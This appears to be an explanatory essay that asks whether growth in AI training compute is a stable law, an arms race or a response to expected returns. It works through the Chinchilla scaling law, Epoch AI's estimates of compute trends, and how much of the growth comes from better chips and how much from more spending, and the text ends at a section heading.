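# Is the Growth of AI Training Compute a Stable Law or an Arms Race Among Developers?

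## What do "scaling law" and "arms race" mean when said of training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that training compute has grown about fivefold a year for the models that use the most. Observers disagree about how to interpret this growth. Some treat it as a regularity to project forward, as the electronics industry did with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Others see a contest in which a few companies buy more computing power because their competitors do, and might stop if the contest ended. A third view is that the companies buy it because they expect to earn the money back.

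Part of the disagreement is about words. "Law" can refer to at least three different relations, and people often use "race" whenever several companies are in a hurry.

### How to count training compute

A language model is a large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model predicts the next piece of a text, a program compares the prediction with what actually came next, and the parameters shift slightly to reduce the error. The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or fragments of words. A single addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOP is a count of work done. The speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second.)

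For a "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a short formula estimates the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP needed per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this approximation against a fuller count for six models and found that the fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher.

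The language model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost 19 years to do this, and a thousand such chips would need about a week. Training compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the time it runs, and both cost money.

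Training compute covers the run that produces one model, but not the experiments before it or the computing that later serves users. Practice varies on how much of the run to include. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, partly because scaling laws describe that stage. This excludes post-training, the later stages that shape a model's abilities and behaviour.

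### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted relation between what goes into training a model (compute, parameters, data) and how well the model predicts. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines scaling laws as "systematic relationships observed" between such factors and performance. They are observed in the sense that researchers get the constants by training many models and fitting a curve to the results.

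The best-known case comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because it could not know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The rest is the reducible loss, which is the sum of A/N^α, the penalty for having a finite number of parameters (N), and B/D^β, the penalty for training on a finite amount of text (D). The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

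The exercise was meant to find the best way to divide a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. It correctly answered 67.6% of the exam-like questions in MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

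The formula also shows how much the loss should fall with more compute. Suppose a developer has 100 times Chinchilla's compute. Since C depends on the product of N and D, the developer can multiply each by ten, giving 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. The parameter penalty falls from 0.083 to 0.038 and the data penalty from 0.163 to 0.086, so the hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12.

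The even split is a fair approximation to the best one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters by writing D in terms of C and N, then finding the N that minimises the loss. This ratio varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes as compute grows. With the 2022 constants, the ratio rises by a little over half when compute increases a hundredfold.

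Those constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team had rounded β in print, which by itself inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a typical dataset size, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The corrected fit gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied around 70. The table shows the hundredfold example calculated with both sets of constants.

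| | Hoffmann and colleagues: Chinchilla | 100 times the compute | Besiroglu and colleagues: Chinchilla | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Parameter penalty | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data penalty | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

After the correction, the reducible loss still falls by slightly more than half, but the floor is higher, so there was less left to gain. One way to read a loss is as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. With the 2022 constants, a hundred times the compute takes that number from about 7 to about 6, against a floor of 5.4. The formula does not show whether so small a change in prediction comes with a large or a small change in what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues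 report that researchers still cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear.

An extrapolation this long also calls for caution. The largest models in the 2022 fit had 16 billion parameters, and the example has 700 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs with more compute than those used to fit it, and the predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. The constants also depend on the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of web text, with the two exponents held equal, and obtained about 0.35 for both. The form of the relation therefore seems considerably more stable than any one set of constants.

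### The formula contains no dates

The formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β takes the amount of compute as given and has no term for the year, the price or the company. Hoffmann and colleagues say that a developer often knows its compute budget beforehand, from how many chips it has and how long it wants to use them, and that the formula helps it use that budget well.

In the hundredfold example, reducible loss halves in just under three years if training compute grows fivefold a year, and in six to seven years if compute doubles each year. It does not reach that point if developers stop increasing their largest runs. The scaling law holds in all three cases, so a stable scaling law does not imply stable growth in compute, and a slowdown in compute would not refute the law.

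The compute trend, which is the year-by-year growth in the compute used by the largest models, is different from a scaling law. When OpenAI charted the trend in 2018, it attributed the growth mainly to researchers continually finding ways to spread one training run over more chips and being "willing to pay the economic cost". Scaling laws don't include willingness to pay, which depends on people and their budgets. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but added that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue".

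Moore's law is a third kind of relation. Like the compute trend, it describes growth over time, but it concerns the number of transistors on one chip, whereas training compute can also grow because someone buys more chips or runs them for longer. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates these relations mathematically. He starts from a scaling law, which he describes as static, and adds a term for the rate at which hardware and software become more efficient each year. He needs that term to plot loss against the calendar, and he has to take the rate from the historical record because the scaling law does not supply one. In his account, Moore's law was never a theorem, and its practical force was as "a coordination device for an industry".

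Scaling laws can still influence spending. A company deciding whether to pay for a much larger run can use a fitted curve to estimate the result before spending the money. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2024, says that "consistent and predictable improvements" led AI companies to expand training aggressively. That is plausible, but a company may at some point use the same curve to decide that the next step isn't worth it. Each further halving of the reducible loss takes roughly 100 times as much compute, so two more halvings after the one in the example would take 10,000 times as much again.

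Developers already depart from the formula when it suits them commercially. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users also cares about the cost of running the model, so it may train a smaller model on far more text than this ratio implies.

### What would count as an arms race

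In the strict sense, an arms race exists when each party's spending rises because the others' spending does. Ordinary usage tends to drop two parts of this definition. The influence must be mutual, so a small company that copies a large one's purchases is only following if the large one ignores it. The rivals' spending must also cause the increase, not just rise at the same time.

The second requirement is harder to check. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. (These figures cover all of the companies' computing, not just training.) An arms race could produce this growth, but so could both companies responding independently to the same customers, the same cheaper chips or the same scaling law. To tell these cases apart, one would have to know how much each company would have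 spent if the other had not increased its spending.

An arms race can be a matter of degree. Suppose two companies would each spend $10 billion on compute if they had no rival, and each adds 50 cents for every dollar the other spends. They settle at $20 billion each, half of it a response to the other. If demand improves and each would now spend $11 billion alone, they settle at $22 billion each. Demand started the increase, and the race doubled it from $1 billion to $2 billion per company. If each company instead added a full dollar for every dollar its rival spent, spending would climb until one of them ran out of money.

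Writers in this field often use "race" more loosely. Hoffmann and colleagues use "the race to train larger and larger models" to describe a trend toward larger models that were trained on too little data. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a "race to the bottom" as competition that leads companies to cut back on safety precautions or quality. Such cutbacks and an escalation in compute could each happen without the other.

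### Three readings of the growth

With these terms in place, the positions in the debate come out as follows.

On the **law reading**, the compute trend, whatever its cause, is regular enough to extrapolate, as people did with Moore's law. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, takes this position. It argues that "extrapolation has been a strong baseline" over the past decade, and that the usual arguments for a coming slowdown (a shortage of data or electricity, investors losing patience) are often not compelling on closer inspection.

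On the **race reading**, developers raise their compute mainly because their rivals do. They then divide it among training, experiments and serving users according to their commercial priorities. The trend in training compute therefore depends on the competition. If developers began competing on another use of the chips, the largest training run could stop growing even while total spending rose.

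On the **returns reading**, developers raise their compute because they expect it to pay, and they would do so whatever their rivals did.

The law reading is a claim about predictability, while the arms-race and returns readings are claims about causes, so the law reading can be true together with either. If a race escalated at a steady pace, one could extrapolate the growth in compute for as long as the race lasted. One could do the same if steadily growing revenue drove the growth. Epoch AI combines the law and returns readings. Its report extrapolates the trend to 2030 and then argues that the investment, over $100 billion for the computers that train a single leading model, will be justified if AI companies' revenues keep growing at their current rate. Bengio and colleagues write that if the investments fail to generate revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and the fivefold annual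 growth "would slow substantially".

The race and returns readings conflict, at least as accounts of the main cause, but the same spending can fit both. Suppose that most customers choose whichever model is best. A rival's larger training run then threatens a company's sales, so the company gains more than before from a larger run of its own. It can expect a good return on that investment, but by the strict definition it may also be in an arms race, since it is spending more because its rival did. Evidence that compute earns money is therefore not enough to decide between the readings. The returns reading, as stated, needs the stronger claim that the spending would have looked worthwhile even if rivals had not increased theirs.

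## How fast has training compute grown, and how steady has the growth been?

Published estimates of how fast training compute is growing differ widely. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers reported doubling times of 3.4 months, six months (fourfold growth per year), and more than two years. Much of the disagreement arose because they counted different models.

### The first measurements

OpenAI's 2018 chart began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, published in October 2017. Over those five years training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is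 good enough when the total rise is that large. For older systems, from 1959 to 2012, it later found that compute doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered only 15 systems. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later systems and argued that growth had stalled, because the largest run of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years before. Both results depended on AlphaGo Zero, which was the high point at the end of OpenAI's series and the starting point of Lyzhov's comparison.

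Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 systems and found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also thought there was a separate group of very large models, starting with an early version of AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest but grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. This second trend was based on only 16 models, and its doubling time could have been anywhere from 8 to 17 months. They chose the 16 by intuition and only afterwards found a statistical threshold that matched the choice, and they said other interpretations were possible.

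### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with 333 compute estimates for models released between 2010 and May 2024. Each model is "notable", meaning it has over 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, is historically important or has many users. The frontier models are those in this set that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

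The method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = a + bt

Here t is the date in years and b is the slope. Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year, so a slope of 0.7 means fivefold annual growth. To see how much the slope depends on which models are in the data, Epoch AI refitted the line to 1,000 random resamples and reported the range that held 90% of the slopes.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval |
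|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable | from February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Frontier | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier, leaving out two AlphaGo models | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Frontier, with the AlphaGo models | from about 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | from about mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

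Epoch AI summarises these estimates as four- to fivefold growth a year. As the second row shows, two years of data are compatible with almost any growth rate, from very slow to extremely fast. The frontier rate barely changes if "frontier" means the top 5 or top 20 models instead of the top 10. It changes a good deal under Epoch AI's 2022 definition, which picked out models well above the average of their time and would have given 3.7-fold growth a year.

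Epoch AI also compared a single straight line with lines that bend at some date and lines that both bend and jump, penalising the more complicated shapes. For notable models as a whole, neither alternative fit reliably better than the straight line. For frontier models, a line with a break fit better in practically every resample. Their growth slowed around 2018, though the break could lie anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. One possible explanation, in which Epoch AI is not confident, is that early researchers had been using far less compute than was available, so they could catch up quickly with small groups of chips, while runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters.

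The growth trend for language models changed later, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. Their training compute started far below that of the largest systems in other fields and grew about tenfold a year while they caught up, then slowed to about fivefold. The training compute of each company's top models grew between about five- and sevenfold a year at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, though the uncertainty intervals are wide. Counting only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gives an estimate of 10.9-fold a year, with an interval from 4 to 63.

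The frontier growth rate of 4.2-fold leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Epoch AI excludes them because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which makes them a poor comparison for other models. Including them raises the fitted line before 2018 and lowers the growth rate afterwards to 3.3-fold. If the fit also allows a jump, the rate is 4.8-fold without the two programs and 4.4-fold with them. The post-2018 rate can therefore reasonably be anything from about 3.3-fold to 4.8-fold, depending on whether the two programs are included and whether the fit allows a jump.

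The training compute of these models is uncertain. Epoch AI once described them as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, over ten times more than any earlier model. Its later list of notable models puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at least 150 times less, possibly because the newer figure leaves out the simulated games. If the later figure is the right one to use, OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise falls to about 1,400-fold. The tenfold annual rate still holds over a shorter period, because Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier.

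Epoch AI checked its growth rates against existing models by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Fourfold annual growth gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. For Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, the two rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate is 5 × 10²⁵.

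The match is close, but both models were in the data used to estimate the four-to-five range. Using only models released by June 2020, Epoch AI gets growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier ones. Those rates, compounded from GPT-3 to December 2023, give about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecast made in 2020 from these rates would have included the actual figure, but in a fifteenfold range.

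### What a straight line can hide

Epoch AI's later fit to 428 notable models released up to September 2025 gives 4.7-fold growth a year, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The interval reflects uncertainty in the average growth rate, not how closely individual models follow the trend. Release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, and the rest is the spread between large and small models of the same period.

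The scale of the plot also makes growth look steadier than it is. The models on the list range from 7.6 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 13 powers of ten. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and then stopped growing for a year, it would fall 0.6 of a power of ten below the trend line. That gap would be about a twentieth of the plot's height, and most readers would take it for noise.

The unevenness is easier to see in the largest run on the list at the end of each year.

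| End of year | Largest run so far | FLOP | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | GNMT (Google's translation system) | 6.6 × 10²¹ | – |
| 2017 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 1.0× |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 (image recognition) | 8.7 × 10²¹ | 1.3× |
| 2019 | AlphaStar (game playing) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 13× |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8× |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.5× |
| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4× |
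| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 19× |
| 2024 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0× |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 10× |

The record for training compute grew about fourfold a year on average from the end of 2019, but its growth wasn't between threefold and sixfold in any of the nine years. It grew by less than 50% in four of them. A record grows less evenly than a trend fitted to many models, and a release in January instead of December moves a whole jump into the next year. Still, a prediction of next year's largest run based on the trend will probably miss by a wide margin.

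Estimates of the growth rate vary widely with the choice of models and statistic. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) used the median training compute of each year's notable models instead of the largest, and found 48-fold growth from 2023 to 2024 followed by 1.35-fold growth from 2024 to 2025. This median depends heavily on which developers publish their figures and how many small models count as notable. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fitted a line through twelve hand-picked frontier models from 2012 to 2026 and found growth of 3.5-fold a year, although the rate calculated from only the first and last models is nearly fivefold.

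The current headline rate also depends on its starting point. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020 for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of four to six. Frontier here means the top five models instead of the top ten. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew only 4.2-fold a year. The rates probably differ partly because the series starts before GPT-3, when the largest language model on Epoch AI's list had used about a ninth as much compute as GPT-3.

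### How thin the recent data are

Many developers no longer publish enough detail for outsiders to work out how much compute they used for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, found that the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Training compute was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how it estimates training compute when the figure is missing. If the developer has described the model and its data, Epoch AI counts the operations needed for training. Otherwise it can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, usually 30–50%. When those facts are missing too, it may infer compute from the model's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. Epoch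 AI has done this for several of the large models on its list.

The last method is poorly suited to measuring a trend because it assumes that a model needed about as much compute as others of similar ability. If a developer improved a model through better methods without using more compute, the estimate would tend to be too high. Epoch AI limits this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency, and it labels these estimates so that users can exclude them.

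Epoch AI also grades the certainty of its records. A "confident" record should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. GPT-4's record is speculative, which, taken at face value, means its training compute could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, little more than twice GPT-3's, to over 6 × 10²⁶, more than Grok 4's. The grade applies to the least certain value in the record, so the compute figure may be more accurate than that. Such errors mostly cancel out in a fit to hundreds of models, but they matter much more at the frontier, where the result depends on a handful of models. An error of a factor of 3 at one end of a five-year comparison changes the annual growth rate by about 25%.

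Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimated that it took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for over three months. Epoch based this estimate on what xAI had revealed about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. xAI's statements were often vague, so the usual estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is also uncertain.

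The only figures for 2026 are informal, and none comes from a developer's own account of a training run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that year's largest runs, which is less than Grok 4 had already used. Most guesses for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on the chips the company probably had, are between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

### OpenAI's electricity as a proxy

Companies sometimes reveal how much computing capacity they have. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reports that the company's capacity, measured in electrical power, was 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. It roughly tripled each year.

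Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the year-end figures to the equivalent of about 103,000, then 386,000, then 1.7 million H100 chips. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about fourfold a year, which is within the range of the compute trend.

The conversion is approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, so growth in the first year could have been anywhere from 2.2-fold (0.25 to 0.55 gigawatts) to 4.3-fold (0.15 to 0.65 gigawatts). The figures probably cover only the computing equipment, but they might include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI also estimated capacity from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. That estimate is nearly the same for the end of 2025 but higher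 for 2024, which makes growth in 2025 about 3.2-fold instead of 4.5-fold.

Even perfect figures for a company's fleet of chips would not show how much compute went into a single training run. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, after giving research and development the larger share the year before. Most of the research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final runs that produce models. The fleet could therefore grow fourfold while the largest run stayed the same size. The largest run could also grow while the fleet stayed the same size, if the company gave it more of the chips or let it continue for longer.

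The number of chips a developer has is only loosely connected to the size of its training runs. By a rough calculation, 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a ninth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% of their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic. That is more than twice the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI therefore had enough chips for a record run, but this isn't evidence that it carried one out. It used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it used to train GPT-4.5.

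Since 2024, broader measures of AI hardware have grown less than fivefold a year. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips for a while if runs last longer or use a larger share of the chips. But if supply grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest run's share would have to double every year for its compute to grow fivefold through share alone.

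### How much regularity the record supports

Models released since the 2024 study are a fairer test of its growth rates than GPT-4 was. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it would reach between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. xAI released Grok 3 that month, with an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The projected range for July 2025 is 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶, and Grok 4 falls within it. The result does not depend wholly on xAI, since the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also from February 2025, is 2.1 × 10²⁶.

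Yet at the end of 2024 the same forecast would have looked badly wrong. It predicted a run of 2 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the largest known run was Gemini Ultra, four to six times smaller. Two months later the gap had closed. The trend has held on average over several years, but short-term deviations from it have depended on when a few companies finished a few very large runs.

By December 2026, three years after Gemini Ultra, the extrapolation gives between 3 × 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 6 to 13 times the compute of Grok 4, which is still the largest known run, and at least three times even the higher informal guesses for 2026 models. An undisclosed run could fill the gap, or the largest runs may have stopped growing at the old rate in the second half of 2025. The public data don't show which explanation is right, and they are thinnest for the period in which a change of strategy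 would appear.

The record gives respectable support to the view that compute growth follows a stable law, though the support is weaker for recent years. Four- to fivefold growth a year reasonably summarizes 2018 to mid-2025, and someone forecasting three or four years ahead could expect to be within a factor of several of the actual figure. Growth was faster before 2018, so the rate has not been constant over the field's history.

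## How much of the growth comes from better chips and how much from more money?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute under two different breakdowns. One divides the growth into using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. The other divides it into higher spending on each run and more computing per dollar.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

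Epoch AI separated the physical factors by fitting exponential trends to the number of chips in a training run, the length of the run and the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, for frontier models released since 2018. The ranges below cover the middle 80% of results from 500 random resamples.

| Factor | Growth per year | Middle 80% | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
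| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | about 27% |

The shares come from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 1.69, 1.53 and 1.41 are 0.52, 0.43 and 0.34. They add up to 1.29, and 0.52 is 40% of that.

The three trends multiply to growth of 3.6-fold a year, but the compute of these models grew about 4.2-fold a year. The figures differ because some models are missing data, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product of the three quantities grew 4.3-fold a year.

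Growth between two particular models can differ quite a bit from the average. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares Google's NASv3, which used 800 chips in 2016, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 in 2024. The number of chips rose 20-fold, but training compute rose about 17,000-fold by Epoch AI's estimates. Faster chips and longer runs must account for most of the remaining factor of 840.

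Using more chips is probably the largest factor, but the estimated range for its share overlaps with that for longer runs. Its share rises to 48% if the analysis covers only the top five models at any time instead of the top ten. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier. In the 22 models with data on this, the share of the chips' top speed that training used rose about 1.1-fold a year, which would explain about 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left this out of the main split because the sample was small.

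### How much more developers spend

Training compute is the cost of a run multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the fivefold growth it reports for training compute. The logarithms of the two rates are 1.25 and 0.40, so spending accounts for 76% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The 90% interval for growth in performance per dollar, 1.36 to 1.66, would put that share between 71% and 80%, and the cost figure is also uncertain.

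Developers can reuse chips after a training run, so only part of the chips' price counts towards the cost of that run. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) charged each run for the value its hardware lost during the run. They assumed that performance per dollar improves by 38% a year (0.14 orders of magnitude), so a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. Three months' use of a new $30,000 chip would then cost about $2,400, plus a share of the servers, networking and electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, while buying the hardware would have cost $800 million.

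Cottier's team found that training costs for 41 frontier models released up to the end of 2023 had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The main difficulty was estimating the cost of TPUs, Google's own chips, which it did not sell. Without the models that used TPUs, costs grew 3.0-fold a year. Pricing the runs at cloud rental rates roughly doubled each model's estimated cost but barely changed the growth rate, which was 2.5-fold a year.

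The table applies the same calculation to these older figures.

| Source of the cost trend | Cost per year | Performance per dollar per year | Implied compute growth | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 3.5× | 1.49× | 5.2× | 76% |
| Cottier and colleagues, all models | 2.4× | 1.38× | 3.3× | 73% |
| Cottier and colleagues, without TPUs | 3.0× | 1.38× | 4.1× | 77% |

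The middle row is less certain than it looks. If frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI's 2024 study found for the years since 2018, then cost growth of 2.4-fold a year explains only 61% of it. Computing per dollar would have had to grow 1.75-fold a year. This is possible, because the 1.38-fold rate leaves out the gains from less precise arithmetic, but the TPU estimates could also be wrong. Spending accounts for most of the growth in every version, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "three quarters".

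The close match in the top row is also partly luck. The cost trend describes frontier training runs, while the performance figure describes all AI chips sold since 2023. The performance figure also covers only the chips, which made up 44% of the average cost in the 2024 study. The rest went on other server parts, networking and energy.

Recent records suggest that spending is growing more slowly. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive known training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. That is about twofold a year, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised the cost about 65-fold. The compute used in the largest known run rose only 25-fold over the same period, so spending would still explain about 70% of the increase. Both records may be too low because developers now disclose so little.

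The physical and money splits agree fairly well because longer runs cost more, as larger ones do. More chips and longer runs together raised chip-hours about 2.6-fold a year, which is 73% of the physical growth. The match isn't exact because faster chips also cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Part of the gain in speed therefore shows up in the money split as higher spending.

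### The part that resembles Moore's law

Of all these factors, only performance per dollar behaves much like Moore's law. It grows 49% a year and so doubles every 1.7 years, somewhat faster than the two years of Moore's law. This growth comes mainly from better chips and gives a developer more compute for the same spending, whereas using more chips or running them for more hours costs more.

Even performance per dollar improves in steps. Epoch AI calculated it by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, it grew by 6% a year. Buyers were mostly choosing the same product during this period. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and H200 still made up 71% of spending, and their price had hardly fallen. Nvidia then began selling its next generation of chips, Blackwell. One of these, the GB300,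 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips made up almost 80% of spending, and performance per dollar had been roughly doubling each year.

If training costs had grown steadily at 3.5-fold a year, spending would have accounted for about 96% of the growth in compute during the flat period and about 64% during the rise. The average of 49% a year is based on twelve quarters and essentially one change of chip generation, which is a short record for establishing a law.

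Performance per dollar also depends on the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. However, Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia, including Nvidia's large profit margin. If Nvidia cut that margin, performance per dollar would rise without any improvement in the chip.

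Compute prices can also rise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. It names OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing, as the most likely cause. When demand pushes up rental prices, a developer can spend more without getting more compute.

The 49% leaves out the speed gained from lower precision. Chips can do more operations per second if they store each number less precisely, in fewer bits. An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit one count equally in FLOP, so developers that switch to 8 bits can record more training compute on similar hardware. Epoch AI's measure of chip performance multiplies operations by bits, which cancels out this gain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold reduction in the power needed for a given amount of training compute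 to lower precision. These gains can't continue for long, since a developer can halve 8 bits only three times before reaching a single bit.

### How long a run can last

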